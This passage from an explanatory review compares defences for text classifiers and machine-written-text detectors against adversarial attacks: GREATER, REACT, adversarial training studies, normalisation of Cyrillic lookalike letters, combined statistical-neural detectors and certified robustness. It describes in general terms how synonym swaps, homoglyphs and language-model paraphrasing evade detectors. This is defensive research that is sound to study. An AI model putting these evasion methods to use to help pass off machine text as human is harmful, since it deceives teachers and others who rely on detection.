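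The quality measures for the ordinary detector aren't very reassuring. GREATER's attack had an average embedding similarity of 0.95, the highest of the attacks that queried the detector. But in the example chosen to show how well it preserves meaning, it changed the "Scottish Parliamentary Constituencies Commission" to the "Grave Parliamentary Constituencies Commission", which doesn't exist.

The protection also depends on the model being trained. Li and colleagues repeated the paraphrasing test at one fixed strength on other detectors. GREATER's training cut the attack's success rate from 82.0% to 1.7% for a large version of XLM-RoBERTa, but only from 63.6% to 35.6% for the smallest model, ALBERT Base.

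### REACT

GREATER's training attack replaces tokens. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) instead uses a language model that rewrites whole passages. Its method, REACT, is meant for detectors with only 32 to 256 labelled training texts.

For each training text, a substitute detector picks the most human-like and the most machine-like text from a growing pool. The three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 then rewrites the training text in the style of the human-like example while avoiding the style of the machine-like one. The rewrite joins the pool, so later rewrites can imitate earlier ones that looked human.

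The detector's loss has the two terms given above, with half the weight on the rewrite, plus a third that compares the detector's internal vectors for a text and its rewrite. If c is the cosine similarity of the vectors, the third term is

- max(0, 0.9 − c) when both texts are machine-written, which pulls their vectors together
- max(0, c − 0.3) when a person wrote the original, which pushes the vectors apart

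This gives the detector a direct lesson from each pair, which is useful when it has only a few dozen texts to learn from.

Duan and colleagues tested REACT on four datasets with four attacks: filling masked words with a language model, paraphrasing with Dipper, translating into German and back, and rewriting with DeepSeek V3.2 to sound human. The attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time on average, 3.66 points less than against the best competing detector in each setting. Success rates ranged from 0.4% on the easiest dataset to 22.9% on texts from RAID. None of the four attacks, as Duan and colleagues describe them, uses the detector while it runs, so the 10% doesn't show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed against REACT.

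REACT's evaluation includes human ratings, but not of the texts that beat the trained detector. Three students rated 100 rewrites from the training attack on how human they sounded, using a scale from 1 to 5. The rewrites averaged 3.56, compared with 3.73 for the human originals and 2.99 for rewrites from a simple instruction to sound human, so the training examples were convincing. For the attacks used in the test, Duan and colleagues give ratings of only one example, and only for three of the four attacks. For that example, the unaltered text scored 2.00, the version with refilled words 1.33 and the back-translation 1.67. The back-translation scored lower than the unaltered text partly because it had changed "elemental combat" in a video game to "elementary combat".

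A text can also be rated highly for sounding human after an attack has changed its content. In the same example, the original described the game in one sentence, without any claim that its writer had ever played it. REACT's training attack turned it into a personal recollection that begins with "there's this game I keep coming back to" and scored 4.00.

### Does training on poor examples help?

An attacked text can be a bad training example if the attack has changed its true label. To test this, Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler and their stricter version, TFAdjusted, on a training set of 9,595 film-review sentences. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each collection to a separate copy of the original data and trained BERT five times on each copy.

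Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences, while training on the stricter examples slightly raised it. Wrong labels could explain the drop. If the true label had changed in 7% of TextFooler's examples, as TextShield's check suggests, BERT would have learned from about 500 mislabelled sentences. But there were also nine times as many TextFooler examples as stricter ones, so the drop could have come from their number rather than their quality. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have separated the two explanations.

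Neither collection made BERT significantly harder to attack. This contradicts Jin and colleagues, who had reported that training on TextFooler's output helped.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found a clear benefit from training on attacked texts. They tested whether unrealistic examples could replace realistic ones, which take longer to produce. A realistic example from TextFooler takes about 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.15 for one of DeepWordBug's unrealistic misspellings. The researchers trained DistilBERT for one round on clean texts and four on attacked ones, then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS. The table gives the share of attacked texts that the classifier still labelled correctly.

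| Texts | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG's News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

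The misspellings helped in every case, but less than TextFooler's synonyms, even with four times as many misspellings. Dyrmishi and colleagues looked at the classifier's internal vectors to see why. The two attacks moved texts in similar directions, but TextFooler's texts spread along more of the boundary between the classes, while the misspelled texts bunched together, so adding more of them gave the classifier examples of much the same kind.

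This result may differ from Morris and colleagues' because the attacks ran at different times. Morris and colleagues generated their examples once, before training. Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new ones in every round, so the classifier was always trained on attacks against its latest weaknesses. GREATER's results are consistent with this explanation, since a fixed set of examples protected its detector much less well. Both Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers less accurate on ordinary film reviews. Training on TextFooler lowered DistilBERT's accuracy on these from 83.7% to 80.5%.

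Realism may not explain the advantage. Dyrmishi and colleagues count TextFooler as realistic because it aims to preserve meaning and grammar, but readers in Morris and colleagues' study weren't sure that its texts kept their meaning. Both attacks in the test also replace words with synonyms, so training on one may be the best preparation for the other, regardless of how good the synonyms are. A test with misspellings as the final attack would show whether the advantage reverses.

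Training on poor rewrites can leave a detector more vulnerable than ordinary training does, at least when it has little other data. Duan and colleagues kept the type of attack the same but replaced REACT's training rewrites with ones from a simple instruction, which their raters had found less human. With 128 training texts from RAID, the average attack success rate was 45.4% for a detector with ordinary training, 61.8% after training on the simpler rewrites and 17.0% after training on REACT's own. On another dataset, the simpler rewrites did help, though less than REACT's.

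Whether a damaged text is a poor training example also depends on the label. A film review that has lost its opinion no longer has a clear sentiment, so training on it can make a sentiment classifier learn the wrong thing. But a machine-written essay is still machine-written after it loses its meaning, which may be why GREATER's detector could learn from texts as damaged as the one about the "Grave" commission.

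### Undoing the edits before classification

Normalisation converts a text to a standard form before the classifier reads it. A program can replace a Cyrillic "а" in an otherwise Latin word with the Latin letter, delete invisible characters, rejoin words split by spaces, and correct spelling. If it turns "frее mоney" with three Cyrillic letters back into "free money", the classifier reads the same text it would have read without the attack.

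Dyrmishi and colleagues ran spelling correction on successful attacks to check how realistic the altered texts were. It filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's, because TextFooler replaces words with correctly spelled synonyms, which a spell checker has no reason to change.

The same limit applies to machine-text detectors. Even perfect normalisation would not undo MOSAIC's paraphrases, synonym swaps and translations. Normalisation can also remove useful evidence, because a detector that only sees corrected text can't use a writer's spelling mistakes as a sign of human writing.

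Normalisation stops attackers from using lookalike letters, which barely harm a text's meaning, as SINAI's entries in the shared task showed. Attackers are left with synonyms, which often spoil the text, or fluent rewriting, which often doesn't. Normalisation therefore increases the damage to the text when attackers rely on word replacement, but makes hardly any difference when they have a good language model.

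*Modeling the Attack* (2025) uses the size of the correction as evidence of an attack. The detector normalises the text, then measures how much the result differs from the submission, by edit distance and by similarity of meaning. It passes these measurements to the classifier along with the text. An essay with 200 Cyrillic letters needs 200 corrections, while few honest writers would submit an essay that needs even one.

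At a false positive rate of 1%, this detector caught 82.6% of machine-written texts under attacks on meaning, such as paraphrasing, compared with 48.8% for a detector with ordinary adversarial training. The large gap is surprising for this type of attack, because a fluent paraphrase should need little correction. The advantage may shrink when a better language model does the paraphrasing.

The false positive rate could also exceed 1% for some writers outside the test. A student with dyslexia or someone writing in a second language may submit an essay that needs many corrections, and such essays could be flagged more often if the human-written texts used to set the threshold needed few corrections.

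A detector that flags damaged text makes clumsy edits risky for the attacker, so the texts that still get through should be cleaner than before. Such a defence can be valuable because it blocks more texts, but it probably won't make the texts it misses less useful to their senders.

### Combining statistical and neural features

*OSTAR* (2025) combines statistical and neural features, as Crothers's classifier did. It adds statistical measurements of a text to a fine-tuned language model and trains the two together. During training, it compares the features of each text before and after an attack, so that the detector learns to rely on those that change least.

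A detector with a statistical and a neural part outperformed existing detectors under attack on three public datasets, its developers report. To evade both parts, an attacker might have to make more edits, which could damage the text. But a language model that rewrites whole sentences changes word choice, sentence length and rhythm together, and may well evade both parts without making the text any worse.

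### Guarantees

All the results so far come from particular attacks, and a new attack may do better. Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof. For a text x and a set S(x) of permitted alterations, it guarantees that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in S(x)

If a defence guarantees the same label for every version of a sentence that an attacker can make with a given list of synonyms, no search through those versions can change the label, however many queries it uses.

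It is rarely possible to check every version of a text that synonym swaps could produce. With 20 replaceable words and ten synonyms for each, there are 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰. A defence can instead classify many copies of the text, each with most of its words hidden at random, and take a majority vote. RanMask, one of the defences that Li and colleagues compared with GREATER, hides words in this way.

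Suppose each copy of a 100-word text shows ten random words, and 85% of the copies get the correct label. An attacker who changes three words can affect only the 27.3% of copies that show at least one of them. Even if all of those copies switched to a wrong label, 57.7% would still be correct, so the majority label is guaranteed to stay correct. With five changed words, the attacker could affect 41.6% of the copies, leaving only 43.4% certain to stay correct, which is too few for the guarantee. In practice, the program estimates the 85% from a sample of copies, so the guarantee is very probable rather than absolute.

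The proof holds even if the set S(x) is not sensible. In the example, the three changed words can be anything, so if an attacker changes "superb" to "dreadful" in a film review, the label is guaranteed to stay positive when it should become negative. A list of synonyms avoids this only if the synonyms are good, and TextFooler's list included "neatest" as a replacement for "dullest". With a very strict list, the guarantee covers only changes that most readers would accept, but it also covers far fewer of the texts an attacker might send.

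CERT-ED is a defence designed to certify against a limited number of inserted, deleted and substituted words. In Li and colleagues' comparison, TextFooler succeeded against it 11.1% of the time, paraphrasing 32.1% and GREATER's attack 62.2%. These attacks can make more edits than the guarantee covers, so the results don't contradict it. A guarantee covering three word changes, for example, doesn't protect a university against a student who has a language model rewrite an entire essay, which changes hundreds of words.
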